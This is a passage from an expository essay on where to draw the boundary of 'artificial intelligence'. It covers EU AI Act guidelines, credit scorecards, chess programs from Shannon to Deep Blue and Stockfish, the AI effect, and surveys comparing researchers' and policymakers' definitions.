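The European Commission returned to credit scoring in May 2026, in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). One example is a system that turns a person's payment behaviour and income into a number to support a decision on a loan or mortgage. The two-part scorecard above uses the same facts. But the example starts with the words "An AI system", so it doesn't help lenders decide whether their scorecards are AI systems. A companion document, *Draft Guidelines on the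 classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), warns that the Act doesn't cover every automated decision-making system, and refers readers back to the 2025 guidelines for the definition.

In June 2026, the law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) noted that financial companies were still finding the definition hard to apply. Consultation on the drafts closed on 23 July, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission intends to adopt final versions by the end of the year. Under a 2026 amendment, the rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Lenders therefore have more time than they expected to work out whether the rules cover them.

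### Levels of learning in two scorecards

"Learning from data" covers everything from adjusting one number to training a large language model. Poretschkin and Naeven sort these systems by how much of the path from input to output the data determine.

| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Hard-coded rules |
| 1 | The numbers in a formula whose form people have fixed | Logistic regression |
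| 2 | Which of several prepared options to use | Automatic selection of the facts to include |
| 3a | The structure itself, as explicit rules | A decision tree |
| 3b | The structure, through similarity to known cases | Judging an applicant by the most similar past borrowers |
| 4 | The features that the system uses to represent its input | A deep neural network |

To try out these levels, Poretschkin and Naeven built two complete scorecards from the same records, leaving out age and number of dependants on ethical grounds. Both scorecards used logistic regression for the final weights and had to follow common industry rules, such as placing at least 5 per cent of borrowers in each bin.

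For the first scorecard, a program chose the bins by growing a decision tree for each fact. It tried possible cut points, kept the one that best separated repayers from defaulters, and repeated this within each resulting group. Another program then chose which facts to include. It added the most useful remaining fact at each step and stopped when the next one improved a measure of accuracy by less than 0.002.

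For the second scorecard, people looked at tables of default rates, chose round numbers such as 3,000 and 5,000 as cut points, adjusted them several times, and kept the facts that passed a fixed test of usefulness.

| | First scorecard | Second scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Bins | A decision tree (level 3a) | People (level 0) |
| Choice of facts | Automatic selection (level 2) | People (level 0) |
| Weights | Logistic regression (level 1) | Logistic regression (level 1) |
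| Overall level | 3a | 1 |
| Chance of ranking a repayer above a defaulter | 85.2% | 85.0% |

The two scorecards are very similar. They use the same bins for late payments, but the first divides income more finely. An applicant who earns 4,000 and has paid late once gets −3 for income and −13 for the late payment on the first scorecard, and −2 and −14 on the second. These add up to −16 on both.

Poretschkin and Naeven see two ways to draw the legal line. If paragraph 42 excludes regression, level 1 may fall outside the Act, level 3 and above fall inside, and level 2 is uncertain. The first scorecard would then be an AI system, but the second probably would not. Alternatively, fitting numbers to data could already count as deriving a model from data, as recital 12 describes. In that case both scorecards would be AI systems, and only fully hand-written ones would fall outside the Act.

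The word "solely" in recital 12 supports the second reading. People chose the second scorecard's bins, but the regression set its weights, so its rules were not defined solely by people. The first reading also makes the law easy to avoid. Poretschkin and Naeven say that merging two similar bins by hand leaves a scorecard at level 3a, but that replacing all of the tree's cut points with human ones "destroys the capability to infer". People would also have to choose the facts by hand to bring the whole scorecard down to level 1. Judging by their results, a bank could make all these changes and lose almost no accuracy.

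Poretschkin and Naeven give each system the overall level of its highest-level part, a rule they adopt without much argument. They have good reason to look beyond the final model, since the logistic regression alone doesn't show what the decision trees contributed. But the rule gives the same label to a scorecard with one learned cut point and one built entirely by a program.

The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is also a matter of degree. If a program may cut a scale from 0 to 100 only at whole numbers, one cut gives 99 possibilities, and the program is choosing from a short list. With 50 cuts there are about $5 \times 10^{28}$ possibilities, so nobody could list them in advance, and the program is in effect constructing the bins. Poretschkin and Naeven accept that a system with only one or two cuts may drop to level 2. Their levels help people treat similar cases alike, but Poretschkin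 and Naeven don't claim that the levels show where AI begins.

### Averages, planners and theorem provers

Even an average can be a model that someone has fitted to data. Suppose a program has to predict tomorrow's temperature with a single number $c$, and chooses the $c$ with the smallest total squared error over the last $n$ days. The answer is the mean:

$$\arg\min_c \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - c)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

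If last week's temperatures were 12, 14, 13, 15, 16, 14 and 14 °C, the program predicts 14. Next week, with new data, it may predict something else. Nobody wrote the number 14 into the program, so it has learned from data in the same basic sense as the scorecard has. Hardly anyone would call it AI, so the learning criterion is too wide.

The Commission excludes such programs because of their performance, but that criterion can also exclude a neural network. Suppose someone trains a large one to predict the tosses of a fair coin. In the long run, it can do no better than a program that always gives heads a probability of one half. A basic statistical rule can therefore match its performance, so by the wording of paragraph 49 the network isn't an AI system. Most people would still call it AI, though useless for this task.

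A defender could instead require learning at level 3 or above. That excludes the average and includes the neural network, whatever its task. But it also excludes ordinary logistic regression, which the Council once listed as machine learning, and it counts only one of Poretschkin and Naeven's two scorecards as AI, even though both scorecards score people in nearly the same way.

The criterion is also too narrow. The planner in F.E.A.R. works out sequences of actions without having learned anything from data. Theorem provers are another example, and researchers have built them as AI since the 1950s. They start from statements that people supply and search for a chain of logical steps that leads to a proof. Given that every multiple of four is even and that 12 is a multiple of four, a prover can infer, in the ordinary sense of the word, that 12 is even. It does this without examples or fitted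 numbers.

Someone who defines AI by learning could say these programs were never AI, but would then have to show what we gain by excluding much of what the field produced in its first decades.

The AI Act avoids that problem by accepting logic- and knowledge-based approaches alongside machine learning. Under the guidelines, these include deductive engines and expert systems. This lets in theorem provers, but it makes the exclusion of "rules defined solely by natural persons" harder to apply, because people write the rules a prover uses, just as they write an email program's filters. A test that separated the two by whether the program reaches conclusions nobody wrote down would also let in a spreadsheet, which does this whenever it adds up a column of new figures.

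## The chess program: a technique that stopped counting as AI

Chess programs, like theorem provers, search for an answer that nobody has written down. For decades researchers treated chess as one of AI's central problems. In 2025 the European Commission used a chess program as an example of software outside its definition of an AI system. The program it described works much like the one the mathematician Claude Shannon proposed in 1950.

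### Minimax and the evaluation function

A chess program can't search to the end of the game. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about $10^{120}$. A machine that examined a million games every second would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. Shannon's program instead looks a few moves ahead, scores each resulting position, and works backwards from the scores to choose a move.

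Programmers call this method *minimax*. Suppose the program can play move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each. Higher scores are better for the program.

| Program's move | Score after one reply | Score after the other | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 2 |

Move B has the highest possible score and the better average. But the opponent chooses the reply, and a sensible opponent would leave the program with 2. The program therefore compares the worst cases and picks A:

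$$\max\big(\min(3, 5),\ \min(2, 9)\big) = \max(3, 2) = 3$$

To look further ahead, the program repeats this at every level, taking the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. A refinement called alpha-beta pruning saves work without changing the result. Once the program has calculated that A guarantees a score of 3, and that one reply to B leaves only 2, it can reject B without checking the other reply.

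The scores come from an *evaluation function*. Shannon gave an example that compares the two sides. Here $\Delta$ means White's total minus Black's, so $\Delta Q$ is 1 if White has one more queen:

$$\begin{aligned} f = {} & 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P \\ & - 0.5(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M + \dots \end{aligned}$$

The first six letters stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. $D$, $S$ and $I$ each count pawns with a different kind of weakness, and $M$ is the number of legal moves. Suppose White has an extra rook, Black has an extra bishop and an extra pawn, White has one more weak pawn than Black, and White has 34 legal moves to Black's 29. The score is 5 − 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so White is ahead by about the value of a pawn.

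Shannon took the values of the pieces from chess players' rules of thumb and described 0.5 and 0.1 as rough estimates. He also warned that the formula is misleading in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to capture one back, White seems to be nine points ahead, so the program should follow the captures through before scoring the position. He wrote that the machine "will not learn by mistakes" and would improve only if somebody improved the program.

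### Deep Blue and its critics

Shannon chose chess partly because people generally believed that playing it well required thinking. He predicted that if a machine succeeded, people would have to either accept that thinking could be mechanised or narrow their definition of thinking.

The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod said in 1965 that chess was the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly on which geneticists did much of their early work. In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe a machine with 480 custom chess chips that examined an average of 126 million positions per second in its longer searches. In three minutes, it could examine every line of play about six moves deep for each side, and it followed forcing lines further. Its evaluation function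 recognised more than 8,000 features of a position, some of which the team had added after an earlier version lost to Kasparov in 1996. Deep Blue was far faster and more elaborate than anything Shannon could have built, but it still chose moves by alpha-beta search and an evaluation function.

IBM said that Deep Blue did not use AI. According to Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, this denial appeared in a list of frequently asked questions on the company's website, which hardly mentioned AI anywhere else. Korf thinks IBM was equating AI with simulating human thought, which would exclude a machine that examines 200 million positions per second. He also guesses that IBM avoided the term because AI had a poor reputation after years of unkept promises, but IBM did credit expert systems, a more respectable branch of the field, with Deep Blue's opening moves. Korf points out that these moves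 came from a stored table, not a set of rules.

Korf's argument is historical. AI researchers had worked on chess from the beginning, and in the 1950s they developed both alpha-beta pruning and the use of approximate evaluation functions. He says that if any technique deserves to be called AI, this one does. This shows that Deep Blue belongs to the history of AI research, but it doesn't settle whether the machine was intelligent, which most of its critics were disputing.

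In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov described the machine's pawn sacrifice in the first game of the 1996 match as "a wonderful and extremely human move" and his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. Others objected that the machine understood nothing and only searched blindly through millions of sequences.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (not the John McDermott who built R1) rejected that objection in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997). He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into unintelligent steps, as the firing of a single brain cell presumably is. Perhaps a grandmaster compares the position with 10,000 others from memory but is aware only of the right one coming to mind. If a computer did the same, people could see each comparison, and the process would seem as unintelligent as Deep Blue's.

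This is a good reply, but it shows only that blind steps can add up to intelligence, not when they do, and a pocket calculator's steps are blind too. McDermott doubted Deep Blue for a different reason, its narrowness. It could win a game but couldn't recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about how it had won. He settled on calling it "a 'little bit' intelligent".

In *AI as Sport* (1997), John McCarthy complained that chess programmers had behaved like geneticists who spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. "We would have some science," he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." Early programs had tried to pick out promising moves, as people do, but from about 1969 programmers got better results by examining every move. People also divide a position into parts, such as the two sides of the board, and consider each separately. McCarthy expected that people could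 play chess on a board 8 squares by 32 almost as well as ordinary chess, while programs of the existing kind would face too many moves to look far ahead. He proposed tournaments with strict limits on computing power, so that programmers would have to find better ideas.

### The AI effect and its misquoted sayings

Researchers have long joked that a technique stops being called AI once it works, a tendency now known as the AI effect. Three versions of the joke are especially popular, and people often misquote or misattribute them.

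The computer scientist Larry Tesler is supposed to have said that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet. Douglas Hofstadter printed that version in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Tesler says in the *CV* on his website that his actual words, from about 1970, were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was describing people who define humanity partly by its unique intelligence, and who therefore conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do is not intelligence.

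The writer Pamela McCorduck observed in 1979 that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good draughts, critics said it wasn't thinking. Daring Fireball's *The AI Effect* (2016) and O'Toole's *Quote* (2024), a post on the history of these sayings, give slightly different wordings of her sentence, but the meaning is the same.

The third saying, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", is usually credited to McCarthy, but the earliest attribution O'Toole found dates from October 2011, after McCarthy's death. Three well-known books about AI repeat it, all relying on a 2012 article. McCarthy may have said it, but the evidence is poor, and others made the same point earlier. People were saying "If it works, it isn't AI" by 1984, and O'Toole traces the general idea to 1971.

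Tesler and McCorduck were talking about whether machines are intelligent or think, while the saying attributed to McCarthy is about what people call AI. The difference matters because someone can consistently hold that Deep Blue was AI but didn't think, since calling it AI may only mean that it used methods from a certain field.

O'Toole gives the example of programs that do algebra and calculus with symbols, which began as AI research but became so successful that people reclassified the subject as part of the study of algorithms. Korf describes the same thing happening to expert systems, whose builders came to see themselves as working in a separate field. He worried that if every successful branch left, AI would keep only its failures and untested ideas.

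Chess hasn't completely left the field of AI. In 2023 the Artificial Intelligence Journal (2023) gave its Classic Paper Award to Campbell and colleagues' paper on Deep Blue.

### A moved standard or a mistaken guess about chess

In the AI effect, people set machines a test of intelligence, and once a machine passes it, they say the test never measured intelligence. They may have learned something about the test from seeing a machine pass it, though changing their minds afterward can also look like cheating.

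Hofstadter's change of mind fits both descriptions. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes a passage from the book in which Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry. After Deep Blue won the opening game of the 1996 match, he told a reporter for an article in The Spokesman-Review, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't."

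In 1979 he had in mind a broad intelligence that could manage poetry as well as chess, and he expected world-class chess to require it. Deep Blue showed that it doesn't, so he gave up the prediction without raising his standard for intelligence. That was reasonable. Someone who judges visitors' fitness by whether they reach the tenth floor should likewise stop doing so on learning that the building has a lift. The visitors who took the stairs are still fit, and Deep Blue's success doesn't suggest that human players don't think.

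McCarthy didn't change his standard after the match either. Eight years before Kasparov lost, he was already complaining in a draft (McCarthy, 1989) that chess programming had become more of a sport and a business than a science, and that machines needed millions of times as much computation as the grandmasters they beat.

The charge of unfairness is more convincing against people who say that Deep Blue can't be intelligent because we know how it works. By that standard, no machine that anyone understood could count as intelligent, and neither could people if scientists came to understand the brain.

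Taking the label away from the technique is also harder to defend. Chess turned out to need less intelligence than people had supposed, but that is a reason to stop calling minimax an AI technique only for someone who called it one because chess seemed to require intelligence. If researchers called it one because of where it came from and what kinds of problem it solves, a discovery about chess gives them no reason to stop.

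### A chess program outside the EU definition

In paragraph 48 of its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission lists "classical heuristics" among the systems outside the definition of an AI system. These are experience-based methods for finding approximate solutions when an exact one would take too long. The Commission's example is a chess program that uses minimax with a heuristic evaluation function, which can assess positions "without requiring prior learning from data". The Commission adds that such methods may adapt and generalise less well than AI systems that learn from experience.

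Two other paragraphs make this difficult to apply:

| Paragraph | What the Commission writes about |
|---|---|
| 39 | Counts "search and optimisation methods" and expert systems as AI techniques, with early systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example |
| 48 | Puts a minimax chess program outside the definition |
| 55 | Mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" that rely on historical data, scientific data or predefined rules |

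Paragraphs 39 and 55 are consistent, because the word "certain" allows some medical expert systems to be AI and others not. One program might chain hundreds of rules to reach a diagnosis, while another only checks whether a patient's blood pressure is above a limit. But the Commission doesn't explain how to tell which systems are AI. Paragraph 39 says the early systems encoded the knowledge of medical experts and drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms, but almost any medical expert system does that.

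Paragraphs 39 and 48 are harder to reconcile, since minimax is a search method. A lawyer could cite paragraph 41, where the Commission says that some systems can infer "in a narrow manner" but fall outside the definition because they have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously. On that reading, a chess program could use an AI technique without being an AI system. But early medical expert systems couldn't adjust themselves either, and the Act makes adaptiveness optional. If a diagnostic program with fixed rules can count as an AI system, it is odd to exclude a chess program because its evaluation function is fixed.

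Deep Blue contained human expertise, as expert systems do, so this feature doesn't separate expert systems from chess programs. Its evaluation function covered matters such as king safety and pawn structure, and its makers improved it after test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. In paragraph 59, the Commission says that AI systems may use "expert-defined rules" to offer more sophisticated reasoning in structured environments, and a chessboard is a highly structured environment.

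So the three paragraphs are consistent only if the chess program and the diagnostic program differ in some further way, and the Commission doesn't identify one. It does say that nobody should apply the definition mechanically and that each system needs its own assessment, which allows both results without explaining them. Whether a chess program counts as AI has little practical effect, because most AI systems face no requirements under the Act. It would matter much more for a company that used search and a hand-written scoring formula for a high-risk purpose.

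### When Stockfish became AI

Stockfish is a free chess program that is stronger than any human player. For years, it chose moves by alpha-beta search, scoring positions with an evaluation function that experts had written by hand. On 6 August 2020, its developers added a small neural network as a second way to score positions. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, they trained the network on the evaluations of millions of positions, and the same search could use either method's scores.

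In one trial of 60,000 games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, which is about 63 per cent of the points. Stockfish 12 was the first full release to use the network by default. The developers stopped improving the hand-written evaluation but kept it for positions that one side had nearly won, where its speed mattered more than its accuracy. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* explains that it made up roughly a quarter of the program's code and that deleting it weakened the program very little. The developers removed it from the development version in July 2023, and version 16.1 was then the first release to rely entirely on neural networks for evaluation. Stockfish kept its search, and the team says version 18 can examine more than 500 million positions per second on the fastest hardware.

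The criteria for AI give different answers about when, if ever, Stockfish became AI.

| Criterion | First version to meet it |
|---|---|
| Detects something and responds | The earliest, because it answers each move with another |
| Seems to make decisions | The earliest, because it chooses among legal moves |
| Searches | The earliest |
| Imitates people | None, because it neither calculates nor plays like a person |
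| Does what people need intelligence to do | The earliest, unless beating people at chess has shown that the task doesn't count |
| Learns from data | The version of August 2020, or an earlier one if tuning counts as learning |

The neural network determines whether the program counts as AI only under the learning criterion, and even then the date it began to count is uncertain. The developers had tuned the earlier hand-written evaluation with Fishtest, a system that plays large numbers of trial games. People chose which features of a position to score, but the results of games helped to set the numbers, much as repayment records set the weights in a credit scorecard. Chess programmers had used games to tune evaluations for decades. *DT eval tune*, a program from 1988, adjusted the evaluation function of Deep Thought, one of Deep Blue's predecessors, using about 868 games between grandmasters.

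Tuning also complicates the Commission's example. Paragraph 48 describes a program that needs no prior learning from data. That description fits Shannon's formula better than the later hand-written versions of Stockfish. The versions with a network use machine learning, so they seem to fall inside the definition. But paragraph 42 excludes some systems that speed up optimisation by providing "learned approximations, heuristics, or search strategies", and a network that scores positions for a search is a learned heuristic. The best argument against applying that exclusion to Stockfish is that it covers models that make a calculation faster while maintaining performance, whereas Stockfish's network made the program play much better.

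When the developers first added the network, they left it off by default, and users could turn it on with an option called "Use NNUE". Someone who defines AI by learning, and doesn't count tuning as learning, would have to say that Stockfish became AI when a user turned that option on. Later versions that still contained both methods could score one position with the network and the next with the hand-written formula during the search for a single move.

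## Drawing the boundary without a single criterion

Stockfish shares search with Deep Blue and learning with Google DeepMind's hurricane model, but Deep Blue and the hurricane model have little in common. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that many ordinary words cover groups like this. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he looks for something that all games have in common. Many games have a winner, but a child throwing a ball against a wall isn't competing with anyone. Chess takes skill, and ring-a-ring-a-roses takes almost none. He finds only overlapping similarities, which he calls *family resemblance*, as in a family where some members have the same eyes and others the same walk.

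"AI" may be a word of this kind. ELIZA and GPT-4.5 both hold conversations. GPT-4.5 and the hurricane model both learned from data. The hurricane model and R1 both do work that used to require human experts. Yet a pocket calculator has almost every feature that ELIZA and the hurricane model share. If so, this would help explain why each single criterion fits some clear examples and misses others, and why people can use the word competently without being able to define it.

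Examples of AI also resemble things we don't want to call AI. Rodney Brooks's toy cars resemble a thermostat, R1 resembles an email filter, and the hurricane model resembles the physics-based programs that came before it. If everything that resembles an AI system counts as AI, most software will eventually qualify. A defender of this approach can require several similarities instead of one, but must then say which ones matter and how many are enough. Wittgenstein accepted that such words have no fixed boundary, and thought people could still draw one for a particular purpose. A legislator could therefore draw one for a law, but would still have to decide where to put it.

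### Three questions instead of one

*AI Snake Oil* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) calls AI an umbrella term for loosely related technologies. ChatGPT, for example, has little in common with the software banks use to assess loan applicants. The book describes an imaginary world where people's only word for bicycles, lorries and spacecraft is "vehicle". They argue furiously about whether vehicles are good for the environment without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means lorries.

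The comparison is a good argument for using narrower words when making claims about a technology. It is less helpful about the boundary, because "vehicle" is a broad word but not an especially vague one. For the boundary, the book considers three questions together:

- Does the task take a person creative effort or training?
- Did the system's behaviour emerge indirectly, through learning or search for example, or did a developer specify it directly?
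- Does the system act with some autonomy and adapt flexibly to its surroundings?

A system can do badly on one criterion and still count as AI. Recognising a cat in a photograph takes a person no training, but programs that do it learned how from examples. Deep Blue's makers wrote its evaluation function by hand, but its moves came from search, and playing chess at that level takes a person years of practice.

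Treating these properties as matters of degree avoids many of the counterexamples that defeat a single criterion. It also leaves a lot to judgement. Suppose someone scores four of the earlier cases from 0 to 2 on each question:

| System | Takes a person training | Behaviour emerged | Autonomous and flexible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Green-button script | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
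| The same script with a trained classifier | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Pac-Man ghost | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With equal weights, the script with the classifier scores higher than the ghost. If the first question counts three times as much as the others, the ghost's total rises to 3 × 1 + 0 + 1 = 4, while the script's stays at 3. Narayanan and Kapoor give no weights and no pass mark, so two people could agree on every score in the table and still disagree about which system is more like AI.

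### Adapting without enough knowledge or time

Wang instead proposes one demanding definition, without expecting it to match everything that people call AI. He starts by observing that a programmer designs a conventional program to do something in a predetermined, correct way, whereas a mind has to do its best with whatever it has. He turns this contrast into conditions by defining intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources.

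The system must be finite, so it has to manage its time and memory. It must work in real time, because new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It must be open, accepting any task or fact in a form it can read, even a fact that conflicts with its existing knowledge. It must also adapt its behaviour based on its experience. Wang counts the attempt to adapt, so a system still qualifies if its adjustments make things worse because the world has changed.

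Wang's definition has the great advantage of avoiding the AI effect, because it doesn't depend on which tasks machines have mastered. A fixed procedure for multiplication was never intelligent under this definition, and a system that adapts remains intelligent no matter how well it performs.

The thermostat, the Pac-Man ghosts and the green-button script don't meet Wang's definition. Neither does the thermostat that learns how long the room takes to warm up, because it adapts to only one task. But the versions of AlphaStar that DeepMind tested also fail, because they had stopped learning, and a neural network that scores loan applicants would fail for the same reason. A chatbot is harder to classify because it accepts requests on almost any subject and uses what someone told it earlier in the conversation, but the numbers it learned in training stay the same. Wang doesn't say whether adapting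 within one conversation would be enough.

Wang can accept these exclusions because he distinguishes a *dictionary definition*, which describes how people use a word, from a *working definition*, which sets a goal for a research project. His working definition guides the design of a reasoning program called NARS. The program assembles small steps as it goes, based on its experience and the time available, rather than following a fixed procedure for each type of problem. It may therefore handle the same question differently the second time. Wang adds that nobody should choose NARS for a job that already has an efficient program. His definition thus does well on Carnap's standard of fruitfulness but badly on similarity. A regulator who adopted it would exempt most of the products that prompted the regulation.

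### What AI researchers do, and who gains from the name

Wang thinks the dictionary definition of AI is fairly clear: it is "nothing but what the AI researchers have been doing." A conference reviewer can use this to decide whether a paper belongs in the programme. The definition includes expert systems, theorem provers and chess programs without requiring them to have anything else in common, and it covers new techniques as soon as researchers take them up.

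Defining AI as what AI researchers work on is circular unless we can identify those researchers without already knowing what AI is. We could identify them by job titles, conferences and university departments, but then we have to decide whose use of the term counts. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawley, 2019) lists developers, the people who deploy their algorithms, journalists, the public, philosophers and theologians, and notes that these groups influence one another. The people who apply the label also have something to gain or lose by it.

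The sociologist Thomas Gieryn studied this kind of motive in a 1983 paper on what he called *boundary-work*, the ways in which scientists mark off their field from others to win authority, funds or independence. One of his examples is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who drew the boundary differently depending on the rival. Tyndall stressed that science was practical and tested its claims by experiment when he compared it with religion, but he presented it as a search for knowledge worth having even without practical uses when he compared it with engineering.

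According to Hawley, McCarthy used the name "artificial intelligence" partly to distinguish his research from cybernetics, the existing study of control and communication in animals and machines. Scientists have fitted curves to data for centuries without calling it AI, but Hawley says some now relabel such methods as machine learning, and hence as AI, to benefit from the excitement. "Statistics" attracts the least public interest, "machine learning" attracts more, and "artificial intelligence" may attract a media frenzy. IBM, by contrast, avoided the label when it denied that Deep Blue used AI. More generally, Wang says that many researchers add or drop the label "AI" as its public image changes.

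A label can be accurate even if someone chose it for advantage. Tyndall's science, for example, was both practical and theoretical. People can also be drawn to the word when no money is at stake. Hawley had written many programs that improve an answer step by step and had never thought of them as learning. But when Hawley ran a small neural network that learns to add binary numbers, watching it make fewer and fewer mistakes felt like creating a tiny agent. Hawley then rebuilt the network's calculations in a large Excel spreadsheet. The enthusiasm faded somewhat, mostly because the work was tedious, but returned two years later when Hawley showed students the original code.

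This definition and the three questions from *AI Snake Oil* give different results for the familiar cases:

| System | Three questions, scored as above | What AI researchers do |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 out of 6 | Control engineers build it, but AI textbooks and papers use it as an example of an agent |
| Pac-Man ghost | 2 out of 6 | Outside the field in 1980, but the subject of an article in a Japanese AI society's journal in 2019 |
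| Green-button script | 1 out of 6 | Outside the field |

The two approaches differ most on the ghosts. A ghost gets the same low score on the three questions in any year, because its code hasn't changed. Going by what researchers do, the ghosts were not AI when Namco released the game but had a good claim to be AI four decades later. The approaches also differ on the thermostat and the script, which score the same on the three questions. AI researchers have argued about thermostats since the 1970s but have shown no comparable interest in macros that click a Save button.

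### What researchers, officials and the public count as AI

In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) showed 98 AI researchers pictures and descriptions of six technologies and asked how far they agreed that each was based on AI. The table gives the percentage who agreed at least somewhat.

| Technology | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Siri, Apple's voice assistant | 93 |
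| Automated licence plate readers | 80 |
| Software that compares booking photographs | 74 |
| Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner | 60 |
| Forward-looking infrared camera | 11 |
| Binoculars | 0 |

The researchers reached a clear majority view on five of the six examples without being given a definition. This is roughly what we would expect if "AI" were a family resemblance term. They disagreed most about the Roomba, which senses a room and moves around it much like the vacuum cleaner in Russell and Norvig's textbook. The survey didn't include a thermostat or a game character, but the result suggests that researchers would be divided about those too.

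Krafft and colleagues then compared researchers' definitions with those in policy documents, using Russell and Norvig's division between definitions that refer to humans and definitions that refer to an ideal standard. Eighteen of the 98 researchers wrote a definition, and 72 per cent of these definitions referred to an ideal standard. The sample was small, and the two people who classified the definitions initially agreed on only 56 per cent of them. A second survey asked 86 researchers to choose from four ready-made definitions, and 65 per cent preferred one of the two that referred to an ideal standard.

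Policy documents were more likely than researchers to define AI by comparison with humans. Krafft and colleagues examined 40 documents about AI that governments, companies and non-governmental organisations published between 2017 and 2019. Of the definitions in these documents, 57 per cent compared machines with human thought or behaviour, and 62 per cent contained the word "human", against 28 per cent of the researchers' definitions. Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

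The comparison is imperfect because a document written for the public may mention people simply to be understood. Still, Krafft and colleagues worried that definitions based on human likeness, which they thought fit hypothetical future machines best, could lead officials to overlook software already in use. Such definitions are less limited to hypothetical machines now that a language model can pass for a person in conversation. The worry is more convincing for software that doesn't resemble a person. In an earlier study of city government, employees did not classify licence plate readers or booking-photo software as AI or machine learning, although most of the researchers surveyed in 2019 called both AI.

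Krafft and colleagues cite a nationally representative UK survey by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal, in which 85 per cent of respondents had heard of AI. Of the 622 who described it, 261 (42 per cent) mentioned computers doing things such as deciding, learning or thinking. Another 155 (25 per cent) described AI as much the same as robots. Many people therefore explain AI partly in terms of apparent decision-making, the criterion by which Pac-Man's ghosts count as AI. But respondents were describing AI in general, so their answers don't show how they would classify a particular ghost or thermostat.

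### From a textbook to the statute book

Governments now have far more definitions to choose from, but *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* traces most of the regulatory and standards definitions to the OECD's, and the OECD's to Russell and Norvig's textbook. The paper draws on 37 studies, selected from 896 academic records, and more than 80 official and policy documents, mostly from the European Union, the United States, China and international bodies.

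In 2019, an OECD expert group adapted the textbook's picture of an agent that perceives its environment and acts on it. It described an AI system as having sensors, actuators (the parts that act) and an "operational logic" that connects them. The OECD's recommendation of the same year turned this into a short definition. The International Organization for Standardization drew on the OECD's work in 2022, and in 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology said it had adapted its definition from both. The OECD revised its wording with the EU's draft law in mind, and the EU then moved its final text closer to the OECD's.

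Russell and Norvig offered the agent only as a tool for analysing systems, whereas a statute has to specify what it covers. The OECD's 2019 definition covers any machine-based system that influences its surroundings by making predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A thermostat can meet that description, as it met Russell and Norvig's. Krafft and colleagues recommended the OECD wording to lawmakers because it covers software in use today, including licence plate readers, but it also covers a great deal else. Later versions added inference, which lenders and lawyers now argue about.

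The borrowed framework also fits some software awkwardly. A program that calculates credit scores has no actuator of its own, because a bank clerk approves or refuses the loan. Read strictly, the 2019 description would exclude it. The expert group avoided this by allowing people to serve as sensors and actuators, which made the AI system a combination of the software and the clerk. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* notes that most people wouldn't understand the term that way.

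Because so many definitions derive from the same source, their agreement is weak evidence that the boundary is right. It mostly reflects officials' preference for copying wording that other officials have accepted, which is sensible when companies sell the same software in many countries. Even so, the definitions vary widely. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) analysed 100 definitions from laws, strategies and agreements in 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions under which a sundial would be AI, and another third don't define AI at all.

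A US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, defined an AI system as any software, hardware or tool that "operates in whole or in part using AI." Under this wording, the green-button script with a trained classifier is an AI system, and so is any other program with an AI part, however small. This settles the argument about parts and wholes, but it still requires a separate definition of AI.

### Calculators, spreadsheets and video games

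American lawmakers often narrow overly broad definitions by listing exclusions. New York City offers an early example of why this might be necessary. *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022) describes how the city council created a task force in 2017 to address the city's use of automated decision systems. The task force quickly got stuck on what counted as such a system. At one hearing, a city agency objected that the proposed definition might include formulas in spreadsheets. By the end of its 18 months, the task force had narrowed its goal to working out which kinds of system to cover.

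The city's later law on hiring tools, which it began to enforce in July 2023, lists spreadsheets among its exclusions. Colorado's 2024 act on AI and two sets of California rules list similar exclusions. Each exclusion depends on how people use the technology.

| Rules | Some of the technologies excluded | When the exclusion no longer applies |
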